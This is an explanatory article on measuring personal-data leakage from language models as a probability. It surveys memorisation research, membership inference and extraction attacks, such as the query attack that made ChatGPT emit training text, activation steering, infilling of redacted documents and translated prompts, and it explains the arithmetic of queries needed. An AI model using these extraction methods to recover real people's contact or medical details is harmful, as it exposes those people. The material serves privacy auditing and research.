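# Measuring personal data leakage from language models as a probability

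## What it means to give leakage a probability

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the web. That text contains personal data, such as email signatures, court judgments, CVs and forum posts under real names, and models can reproduce parts of it word for word. Regulators want to know the leakage probability, which is the chance that a stated attacker or user obtains a stated item of personal data within a stated number of queries. If the attacker or user, the item, or the number of queries is left unstated, two honest testers can report very different figures for the same model.

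### How a model turns probabilities into text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If y(v) is the score of token v and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of v coming next is

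P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete.

A sampling scheme is the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a company's old emails were in the training data, and one of them contains the line "You can reach Marta Quill on 01632 960417" (an invented person and number). A user types the line up to "on", and the model continues with "01632 960". For the next token, it gives 60% to "552", 30% to "417" and 10% to "100". Greedy sampling always takes the most likely token, "552", so it never produces Marta's number. Random sampling at temperature 1 uses the probabilities unchanged, so it completes her number from this point 30% of the time. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution,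 and at 0.5 the three probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. A higher temperature flattens it, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2 at temperature 1, the probability of "417" rises to a third.

One prompt can therefore give many different outputs, because each token is drawn at random and depends on those before it, so an early difference can change the rest of the reply. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model built for research. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 36 tokens under greedy sampling, but it ranked the true 37th token second, and its output diverged from the original from there. A tester who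 used only greedy sampling would have marked the passage as safe, but with top-k sampling (k = 40) the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full 50-token continuation in a single attempt.

### Memorisation and what raises it

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training text, so that someone can make the model reproduce it. Extraction is the recovery of that text from the model's outputs or weights. Repetition in the training data is among the strongest causes of memorisation. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied its effect in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and often private dataset. They put email addresses and phone numbers into that dataset between 1 and 50 times each. From LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, they recovered 16.4% of the items that appeared five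 times, 64.4% at ten times and 94.7% at twenty. From Gemma-3-1B, a Google model of similar size, they recovered almost nothing at ten repetitions and 61.7% at fifty, so no single number of copies is safe for every model.

Memorisation also depends on how much other text the model is trained on. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted made-up biographies and other passages into the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and models with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. Passages inserted only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised by the end, while those inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread throughout. This is one reason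 to worry about fine-tuning, which comes last. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the share of passages memorised in fine-tuning by 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the dataset. The estimate is rough because they fitted it to only five model sizes.

### Which data, and what kind of access

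Most extraction experiments look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, which a pattern-matching program can often find. European law covers more, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual (CADE, *EU drops plan to revise definition of personal data in GDPR review*). "The goalkeeper of the village under-15s has epilepsy" contains no name, email address or phone number, but anyone in the village knows who it is about. How easily an outsider must be able to identify the person for the sentence to count as personal data is a separate legal question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states' governments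 agreed in October 2026 to keep it as it is. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

A test that counts phone numbers and email addresses therefore measures only part of what the law protects. The leakage rate for one type of detail also cannot be assumed to hold for another. Wei and colleagues found that their models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification codes differently from other details, even within a single biography.

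Access to models also varies. Someone who can only send queries sees only the replies, while someone who has the weights can read the probability of every token, choose any sampling scheme, and run the model as often as their hardware allows, without being monitored. Commercial services fall at various points in between. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compared several of them. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 returned no token probabilities and gave users no control over sampling. Anthropic's interface for Claude also returned no probabilities but allowed some control over sampling. The interfaces for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens. A company can tighten these settings on its own service at any time, but it can't change what people can do with weights they have already downloaded.

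### Membership inference

Much of the privacy literature measures membership inference, which is different from leakage. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, say Marta's email, and tries to guess whether the developer trained on it. Learning that it was in the training data can be damaging in itself if the data came from, for example, a clinic.

Two rates describe such an attack. The true positive rate is the share of training records that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. Suppose a tester tries an attack on 1,000 emails from the training data and 1,000 that were never in it, and it flags 60 from the first group and 10 from the second. The true positive rate is 6%, the false positive rate is 1%, and six flags in seven are right. If only 100 of 100,000 emails were in the training data, the same attack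 would flag about 6 of those 100 and about 999 of the others, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. For this reason, researchers care most about how many true positives an attack finds when false positives are very rare.

Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random training record higher than a random record that wasn't in the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks on pretrained models of up to a billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. Fine-tuned models are easier targets. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), an attack on two small models fine-tuned on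 Wikipedia text reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91.

None of these figures is a leakage probability or a safe substitute for one. Noor and colleagues tested whether scores from a recent membership attack could distinguish the training items they were able to extract from those they were not. Pooled across models, the scores did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason, proving that a limit on how well anyone can detect a record's presence in the training data does not, in general, limit how readily the model will emit the text.

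### Five things a leakage probability must specify

The question "What is the probability that the model leaks Marta Quill's phone number?" has no answer as it stands. The invented figures below all concern the same model and the same phone number.

| What the tester asks | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does one random sample contain her number exactly as the email has it, if the attacker knows the words before it? | 2% |
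| The same, but any way of writing the number counts, such as +44 1632 960417 | 3% |
| The same as the first row, but the attacker knows only her name | 0.01% |
| The same as the first row, but with 100 samples | 87% |
| The same as the first row, but averaged over 1,000 employees | 0.02% |
| How often would one guess be right without the model, given everything but the last three digits? | 0.1% |

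In the second row, the event changes. Noor and colleagues count a success when the target address or number appears anywhere in the output, whereas Borkar and colleagues require the next 50 tokens to match the training text exactly. An event can also cover more than one person. The chance that at least one employee's number appears is larger than the chance that Marta's does. A company assessing its overall exposure may well want the first figure, but the second is more useful to Marta.

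What the attacker knows makes a larger difference. Wei and colleagues report that when the training data held 16 copies of a biography, attackers who knew most of its contents could infer the missing details from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the attackers had only the name. Testers usually supply the exact words that came before the secret. This can look artificial, since a person who has the email up to the number will often have the number as well, but an attacker could guess a phrase like "You can reach Marta Quill on" without seeing the email.

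The 87% in the fourth row is one minus the chance of missing 100 times in a row. Repeated attempts are a realistic threat because an attacker can often check a phone number or card number by other means and discard the wrong answers, as Hayes and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. The specification should include the sampling scheme here too, because under greedy sampling a hundred identical queries would return the same wrong number a hundred times.

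The average in the fifth row can be correct and still badly mislead Marta. Suppose that ten employees, including her, each have a 2% chance because their numbers are in heavily copied signature blocks, while the other 990 employees' numbers appear once and have a chance near zero. The average is then a hundredth of Marta's own risk. Real averages also combine very different risks. Noor and colleagues extracted 831 of 2,400 test items (35%) from LLaMA-3.2-1B with ordinary fine-tuning, but the 2,400 included items that had little chance of coming out and items that nearly always did. Rates also vary by dataset. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned one model on several collections, it memorised 0.015% of passages from general web text and 4.6% of those from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, a rate about 300 times as high.

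Finally, the baseline probability is the chance of getting the item right without the model, or with a model not trained on that person's data. Someone who knows only Marta's area code must guess six digits and has one chance in a million. Someone who also knows that all the company's numbers begin with 960 has one chance in 1,000, and someone who finds her number on the company's website doesn't need the model. The baseline should allow the same number of attempts as the attack. A hundred different guesses at the last three digits succeed 10% of the time, so 10% is the figure to compare with 87%.

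Researchers disagree about whether to subtract the baseline. Borkar and colleagues discard every passage the model could already complete before fine-tuning, because they want to know what fine-tuning caused. Liu and colleagues hold that extraction should be judged by the absolute probability, since a model can do harm by emitting text that was easy to predict, for instance by repeating information in a setting where it does not belong.

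Researchers have four main ways to get a number, and each handles these choices differently. They can attack a model and report the share of tested items they recover. They can use token probabilities to calculate the chance that the model will produce a particular string, without having to generate it. They can prove an upper limit with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee on how much one person's data or one record can change the result. This usually involves adding random noise during training. Finally, they can plant artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data and test whether the model assigns them higher probability than similar strings that were not in the data.

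## Counting the personal data that attacks recover

The simplest way to measure leakage is to attack the model and count the personal data it reveals. The great strength of this method is that it demonstrates leaks directly. If Marta Quill's phone number appears in both a reply and the training data, we can conclude, without any theory of memorisation, that the model can disclose it. The tester needs no more access than an attacker has, so the result also shows what an attacker could do and how much it would cost. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. An earlier attack had suggested that ChatGPT leaked less than any other model they examined. A regulator can act on such a finding without judging the assumptions behind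 a calculation.

### The procedure

The tester chooses which training items to look for and what the attacker knows. They then query the model, search the replies for items of the right form, check each one against the training data, and calculate a leakage rate from the matches.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with seven open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. The targets were 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original emails and in the Pile's copy. In one version of the attack, the attacker knew only what an email looks like. The researchers gave each model a blank email header 5,000 times and let it write up to 256 tokens each time. They then collected every distinct string that had the form of an email address and kept those on the target list.

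GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 4,963 distinct address-like strings per run, of which 374 were real addresses from its training emails. Each run gives a count of the distinct real addresses found, here 374, and two ratios.

Recall = training items recovered / training items tested = 374 / 86,689 = 0.43%

Precision = training items recovered / items of that form in the output = 374 / 4,963 = 7.5%

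Recall is the extraction rate. A company that wants to know how much of its data can leak will look at recall, while precision matters more to an attacker, who has to decide which addresses to trust. None of the three figures is the chance that one query leaks an address, because a single reply can contain several addresses, and an address that appears in twenty replies is counted only once. Counting every appearance could exaggerate the leakage. Nasr and colleagues point out that a model that emitted one memorised passage thousands of times would get a high count while revealing almost nothing.

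### Strings that only look like personal data

Counts of leaked personal data can be far too high if the output isn't checked against the training data. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B, a smaller open model, for contact details, it produced 1,632 distinct address-like strings per run, but only 27 were in the training emails. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were real. Without the check, a tester would have overstated the number of leaked addresses by a factor of 60. Earlier researchers had run the same prompts on the same model and reported 245 addresses without separating real ones from invented ones.

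Counting address-like strings without checking whether they are real can also rank models wrongly. With blank headers, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia wrote more address-like strings than GPT-J-6B (6,382 against 4,963) but fewer real addresses (263 against 374).

Some published "extraction rates" count detected PII without checking whether it belongs to real people. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports a rate of 0.5% to 1.2% for synthetic text meant to replace private data. This is the share of samples in which a program detected anything resembling PII, and the paper treats it as a proxy. The rate could be 1% even if the text contained no real person's details.

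Even a match with the training data can mislead, because some addresses are so common that a model will produce them in almost any context. *Leak It* (2026) therefore tested each document twice, using 500 documents from the Pile that each contained an email address or phone number. In the first test, the attacker gave the model the text just before the address or number and drew 32 samples. In the second, the attacker used text that didn't belong to the document. A document counted as leaked only if the exact address or number appeared in the first test and not in the second. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 35.8% of the documents containing code or configuration files leaked, as did 12.1% of the prose documents, or about one document in six overall. With 410 million parameters, the rates were 12.6% and 4.0%.

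A model can also guess a correct email address, since many companies build addresses from employees' names. Makhlouf and colleagues count such guesses as leaks because they still expose a real person's contact details.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The best-known early count is in Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 candidates using several statistical signs of memorisation. They searched for these on the web by hand, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. Leaving out news stories, 46 contained individuals' names, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals and half for businesses. The 33.5% success rate measures precision, the share of selected candidates that proved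 genuine, rather than the share of GPT-2's training data that could leak.

The slow manual check limited that count. Three years later, Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from GPT-2 and compared them automatically with nine terabytes of web text. They found 165,628 distinct 50-token sequences that matched exactly. One long passage can contain many such sequences, so it would be wrong to divide one count by the other, but GPT-2 hadn't changed, and the earlier count had missed most of what it could leak.

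Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which they could reach only through OpenAI's paid interface. Under the attack they had used on other models, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a copied 50-token passage. They then found a kind of input that made the model drop its conversational style and emit training text about 150 times as often. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal data, 16.9% contained PII that also appeared in their web collection. Among outputs that seemed to contain PII, 85.8% contained PII that matched the collection. The 16.9% is a share of outputs under a deliberate attack and is a poor measure of how many people were affected, a number they put only in the dozens.

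They told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) cite work that has since extracted training data from GPT-4, a later production model.

Outsiders find it hard to produce comparable figures for commercial models because companies keep their training data secret. A company can use that data to calculate both precision and recall. An outside tester can estimate precision by searching the web for leaked phone numbers, but can't calculate recall without knowing how many numbers were in the data.

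Readers should also check what a "leakage rate" for a recent commercial model measures. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) reports how often models repeated personal data visible in an image the user had just supplied: 38.2% for GPT-5.2, 60.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 74.4% for Claude 4. This repetition can be a real privacy problem, but it doesn't show what the models memorised in training.

### Fine-tuned models

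Fine-tuning allows a cleaner experiment, because the tester knows what was in the added data and can test the model before and after. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* and distinguished three kinds of attacker. The first could only query the model, the second also had the sentence surrounding the missing detail, and the third had both that sentence and a list of candidates. In one experiment, the attack recovered 23% of the PII with a precision of 30%, after the researchers had removed items that the model could already produce. Drawing more samples raised recall but lowered precision, because a growing share of the extra output was invented.

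*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) applies a similar control to newer models, including Llama 3 8B. Every email address in its experiments appeared exactly once in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers first queried the original models to exclude addresses those models could already produce. The attacker started from random snippets of web text and had no knowledge of the documents, so the counts are lower bounds on how many addresses could be extracted.

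Companies often fine-tune a model for a task in which names are irrelevant, such as sorting documents. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model learns them anyway. The personal data appeared only in the input documents, never in the answers the model was trained to produce. One dataset contained synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The small model Llama 3.2 1B leaked more from the English and Spanish documents than from the German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference was statistically clear, but it may not reflect memorisation alone. The attack's overall success rate on this dataset was already 10.0% before fine-tuning and rose only to 11.3% afterwards. Some of the synthetic details were placeholders such as "John Doe", which a model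 can produce without having seen the document.

The same researchers used 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They gave the fine-tuned model the 50 tokens before a person's name and generated the most likely continuation. The model produced the correct name only once. When they counted any name that occurred anywhere in the hospital data, they found 1,334 distinct names. However, the original model, which had never trained on these records, produced 719 such names under the same conditions. Presumably many were ordinary German names.

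Szep and colleagues used a stronger attack, which reworded the request, and raised the count for the fine-tuned model from 1,334 to 17,725 distinct names. They conclude that the standard attack gives only a lower bound on memorisation. But the reworded request also produced 17,282 matching names from the original model. Most of the increase therefore came from getting the model to write more names, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning made the model memorise more.

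The results also suggest that repetition only partly explains leakage. Makhlouf and colleagues, pooling all their runs, recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. In the hospital data, by contrast, repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often names came out. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more in such cases. A company fine-tuning a model can't assume that rare names are safe or that the most frequent names will leak first.

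### Better attacks find more

A verified count is a floor. It shows that an attacker can obtain at least this much, and someone with a better method, more information or more queries may obtain more. (A count of zero has a further limit, because a test with few attempts can easily miss a rare leak.)

A reasonable test can greatly underestimate how much text a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced, gave it the beginning of each, and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5% correctly, while a closely related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75% of the same passages. The chat training had made the memorised text hard to detect with an ordinary test but had not removed it.

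In experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, giving attackers real training text helped a lot with recovering phone numbers but only a little with addresses. Attackers who had the first twelve words of real training emails recovered 180 phone numbers and 413 addresses from GPT-J-6B per run, compared with 76 and 374 for attackers who used blank headers. Each kind of attack also misses some text that the other finds. Nasr and colleagues examined 5,010 passages that GPT-J-6B would complete when given the text before them. Attacks that started from unrelated scraps of text recovered only 1,799 of these, even after generating hundreds of billions of tokens, but they also recovered 618 passages that the model had not completed when given the preceding text.

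An attacker can recover personal data with a prompt in a different language from the original document. Nazare and colleagues took English web pages containing an email address, phone number or Twitter handle and gave seven models the 200 tokens before it. GPT-J-6B produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses exactly, and 121 when the researchers translated the same passages into French. Translation reduced recovery less for models with more multilingual training. Qwen2.5 7B, a Chinese model, produced 328 addresses from the English passages and 227 from the Spanish translations, or 69% as many. The highest such percentage for any model was 91% for Twitter handles and 29% for phone numbers. Web searches for a sample of 600 translations found no copies, so the models had probably not trained on the translations.

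Paraphrasing the text weakened the attack more than translating it did. With English paraphrases, the models produced about a quarter to a third as many addresses and handles as with the original text. An attacker who remembers roughly what a page said is therefore much less dangerous than one who has a faithful translation. These results call for some caution because the developers of the Llama and Qwen models have not confirmed that the pages were in their training data, and because a person's name in the passage can make a handle or email address easier to guess.

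An attacker can also start from redacted documents. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, whereas conventional models write from left to right. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned a diffusion model called LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron emails. An attacker recovered 16.3% of the email addresses using only the text before each one, and 40.5% using the text on both sides, with only the address blacked out. The two-sided attack recovered just 1.4% before fine-tuning, so guessing explains little of the result. The scenario is plausible because a court might order a company to release redacted records after it has trained a model on the originals.

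Which of two models leaks more can depend on the attack, as a comparison of LLaDA with LLaMA-2-7B, a conventional model of similar size, shows. Given only the preceding text, LLaMA-2 leaked 35.9% of the addresses, more than twice as many as LLaDA. Given redacted documents, LLaDA leaked more than 35.9%. LLaMA-2 again leaked more than LLaDA, at about 50%, when the attacker generated 16 candidates for each address and used the text after the gap to choose among them.

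Someone who has a model's weights can also alter its internal calculations while it runs. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, searched for a fixed adjustment that makes a model more likely to write personal data, and they needed no access to the training data to find it. The table shows how many distinct training email addresses each attack recovered from two models trained on Enron emails.

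| Attack | GPT-Neo | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Lukas and colleagues | 1,392 | 5,100 |
| Method of Carlini and colleagues | 2,428 | 4,841 |
| The Carlini method with the internal adjustment | 2,442 | 6,542 |
| Prompts optimised for the model | 2,363 | 6,666 |
| Optimised prompts with the internal adjustment | 2,152 | 6,817 |

No attack is best for both models. With the adjustment, the Carlini method recovered 1,701 more addresses from Phi-2 but only 14 more from GPT-Neo, and the optimised prompts did slightly worse on GPT-Neo. An attacker who combined methods could recover more than the highest figure in each column, because the items recovered with the adjustment were largely different from those recovered without it.

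The number of queries matters too. To estimate how much more they would have found with a larger budget, Nasr and colleagues used the Good–Turing method, which relies on how many items have appeared only once so far. In its simplest form,

chance that the next memorised output is new ≈ items seen exactly once / all memorised outputs so far.

If a tester has collected 1,000 memorised outputs and 700 of them are passages that appeared only once, the next memorised output has about a 70% chance of being new. More than 93% of the distinct passages recovered from ChatGPT had appeared only once, so many more remained to be found after the $200 had been spent. The method gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct memorised 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues thought this was far too low, because the same method had underestimated the total for GPT-J-6B until they had collected far more output. By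 comparing ChatGPT with that model, they estimated that the total was probably in the hundreds of millions.

Using too few queries can reverse a comparison between models. After a billion tokens of output, Pythia 1.4B had emitted about 811,000 distinct training sequences and GPT-J-6B about 591,000. With more queries, Pythia's output began to repeat sequences sooner, and GPT-J-6B eventually emitted more distinct ones.

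## Calculating the chance that a model produces a given string

A tester who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given string, without waiting for the string to appear in the output. This works even if the chance is one in a million and an attack would almost certainly miss the string. Hayes and colleagues developed this method in their 2024 paper because they thought the usual test misstated the risk.

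The usual test is discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The model continues with greedy sampling, and the passage counts as extractable only if the output matches the suffix exactly. Developers have published results from this test for new models, including Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The test takes little compute because it needs only one output per passage, but it gives only a yes or no result. Most users of language models get randomly sampled replies and can ask again.

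In one example from the 2024 paper, Pythia 12B was given the opening words of a former Japanese handball player's Wikipedia entry, which was in its training data. With greedy sampling, the model wrote that he competed in the 1984 Olympics. The year in the entry is 1988, so the test would have marked the entry as safe. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the model reproduced the entry's text, including the correct year, in about one attempt in eleven.

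### From token probabilities to a number of queries

To calculate the chance, the tester runs the whole passage through the model once. At each position in the suffix, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the true text so far. The tester adjusts these probabilities for the sampling scheme and notes that of the true token. If the suffix consists of the tokens z₁ to zₘ, the chance that one query produces all of it is the product

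p_z = P(z₁ | prefix) × P(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × P(zₘ | prefix, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁).

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a string gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token suffix in which every token has a probability of 90%. The chance of the whole suffix is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token it would be about 61%, and at 80% only 0.0014%. Even a 1% chance of producing a long passage therefore means that the model gave the true token a high probability at almost every step.

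The chance that one query fails is 1 − p_z, and the chance that n independent queries all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ.

A training item meets the test of (n, p)-discoverable extraction if this chance is p or more. Rearranging gives the number of queries needed:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

Greedy sampling failed to reproduce the Pythia 12B passage, but top-k sampling produced it 16.2% of the time. For a 90% chance of producing it at least once, n must be at least log(0.1) / log(0.838) = 13.03, so an attacker needs 14 queries. The table gives the same calculation for other values, including the invented 2% chance for Marta Quill's phone number.

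| Chance per query (p_z) | Queries for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 342 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 1,379 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed results matched the calculated ones. The calculation takes no more computation than the greedy test. The same pass through the model can also be used to calculate the chance for a shorter prefix, another temperature or a different k, because only the arithmetic changes.

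### When the greedy test is too low, and when it is too high

The main experiments used 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes and top-k sampling (k = 40). Few of the matches could have been guesses, because the model tested was far less likely to reproduce emails it had never seen.

| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate with top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
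| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The maximum is the share of emails that an attacker could extract with unlimited queries. It falls well short of 100% because top-k sampling gives a suffix zero probability if any of its tokens ranks below fortieth. For Pythia 2.8B, this was true of roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 emails. The maximum therefore depends on the sampling scheme as well as the model. Under plain random sampling, every string has a nonzero probability and the rate would eventually reach 100% with unlimited queries, so "maximum extraction" is a poor name for the worst case.

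With realistic numbers of queries, the greedy rate can be too low or too high. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate is 1.3%. If a tester counts every email with at least a 10% chance of coming out, the measured rate passes 1.3% after a few queries. If the tester requires a 50% chance, it takes more than 17 queries, and for a 99.9% chance it takes more than 169. A user who sends fewer than ten queries is almost certain to extract very little, so the greedy rate overstates the risk for that user.

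The greedy test can overstate the risk because it treats the model's most likely token as certain. Suppose the model gives each true token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 90%. Greedy sampling reproduces the suffix every time, while sampling at temperature 1 reproduces it about once in 200 attempts. The greedy rate is the right measure only for services that always use greedy sampling.

The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection. With top-k sampling at the same p, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of queries. A company that relied on the greedy test would have chosen GPT-Neo, which leaks more when sampled.

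The choice of k also affects a casual user and a persistent attacker differently. When Hayes and colleagues set k to 2, about 1.5% of emails had at least a 10% chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output after a single query, a higher rate than with k at 40 or 80. With more queries, the larger values of k gave higher rates. A small k makes the model produce its most likely text sooner, but it also rules out text that a larger k would eventually produce.

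### Text that is almost right

p_z includes only exact matches, so it leaves out an output that reproduces a whole medical note except for one comma. Hayes and colleagues therefore define a looser version, which includes any output within a chosen distance of the true suffix. The distance can be the number of tokens that differ, or the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

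The tester must now add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant, which is difficult because there are so many. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that with a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with up to two substituted tokens. Sampling also requires many outputs. If the variants have a combined probability of 1%, a tester needs about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. At 0.1%, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 outputs for a single passage.

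The solution is a form of beam search, which follows several continuations at once. The program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. At the last token, it instead adds up the probabilities of all those among the 800 that are within five edits of the true text. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other acceptable variants earlier. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

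The search finds most of the continuations that matter because memorised text largely follows the model's first choices. Any token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with at least a 0.1% chance can therefore contain no more than nine of them.

Allowing small edits greatly increased the measured risk. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing it with up to five edits. The next table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data.

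| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per query | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Some passages could come out almost word for word but never exactly. With LLaMA 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *Gatsby* reached a 0.1% chance of being generated per query only when the researchers allowed edits, and 1,289 of these had no chance of an exact match. Across the 1,606 passages, the chance of a near match averaged 8.6% and was as high as 86%. The differences were often trivial, such as an extra space after a dash.

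For personal data, a tolerance of five edits can be too generous. In the handball player's entry, the greedy output differed from the true text by five tokens in 50, so it would have counted as a near match despite giving the wrong Olympics. A phone number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else. A better test would require the sensitive detail to be exact and let the words around it vary. Testers who use ready-made software may be limited to exact matches. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, offers (n, p)-discoverable extraction only for those.

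### A number for each text

The calculation gives each passage its own probability, so it can reveal risks that an average hides. Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied it to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated the chance that a model would produce the next 50 tokens given the previous 50, and counted those tokens as extracted if the chance was at least 0.1%.

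Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Yet 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay within suffixes that the model had at least a 1% chance of producing, and 43% lay within suffixes that it had at least a 50% chance of producing. Only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta, met the 1% threshold. A book's author can therefore learn almost nothing about their own book from a low average rate of memorisation across the training data, and neither could the subject of a court judgment or medical file learn much about that document.

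The result also depends on how much of the text an attacker already has. Lengthening the prefix from 50 tokens to as many as 800 made more suffixes extractable, but the increase levelled off and large parts of some books were never extracted.

An attacker can sometimes extract a string with a low p_z in far fewer attempts than the formula for n suggests, because the formula assumes repeated random sampling. Using a deterministic search instead, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only its first few words. They also report that text with around a 0.1% chance per query, which would take about a thousand attempts by random sampling, often comes out almost word for word in one deterministic run.

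Some probabilities are too small to matter to anyone who samples at random. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found passages that Llama 3.1 70B had clearly memorised even though it had almost no chance of producing them. If each query has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ queries for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The paper proposes calling text extractable only if there is good evidence that the model memorised it and a fixed procedure can almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

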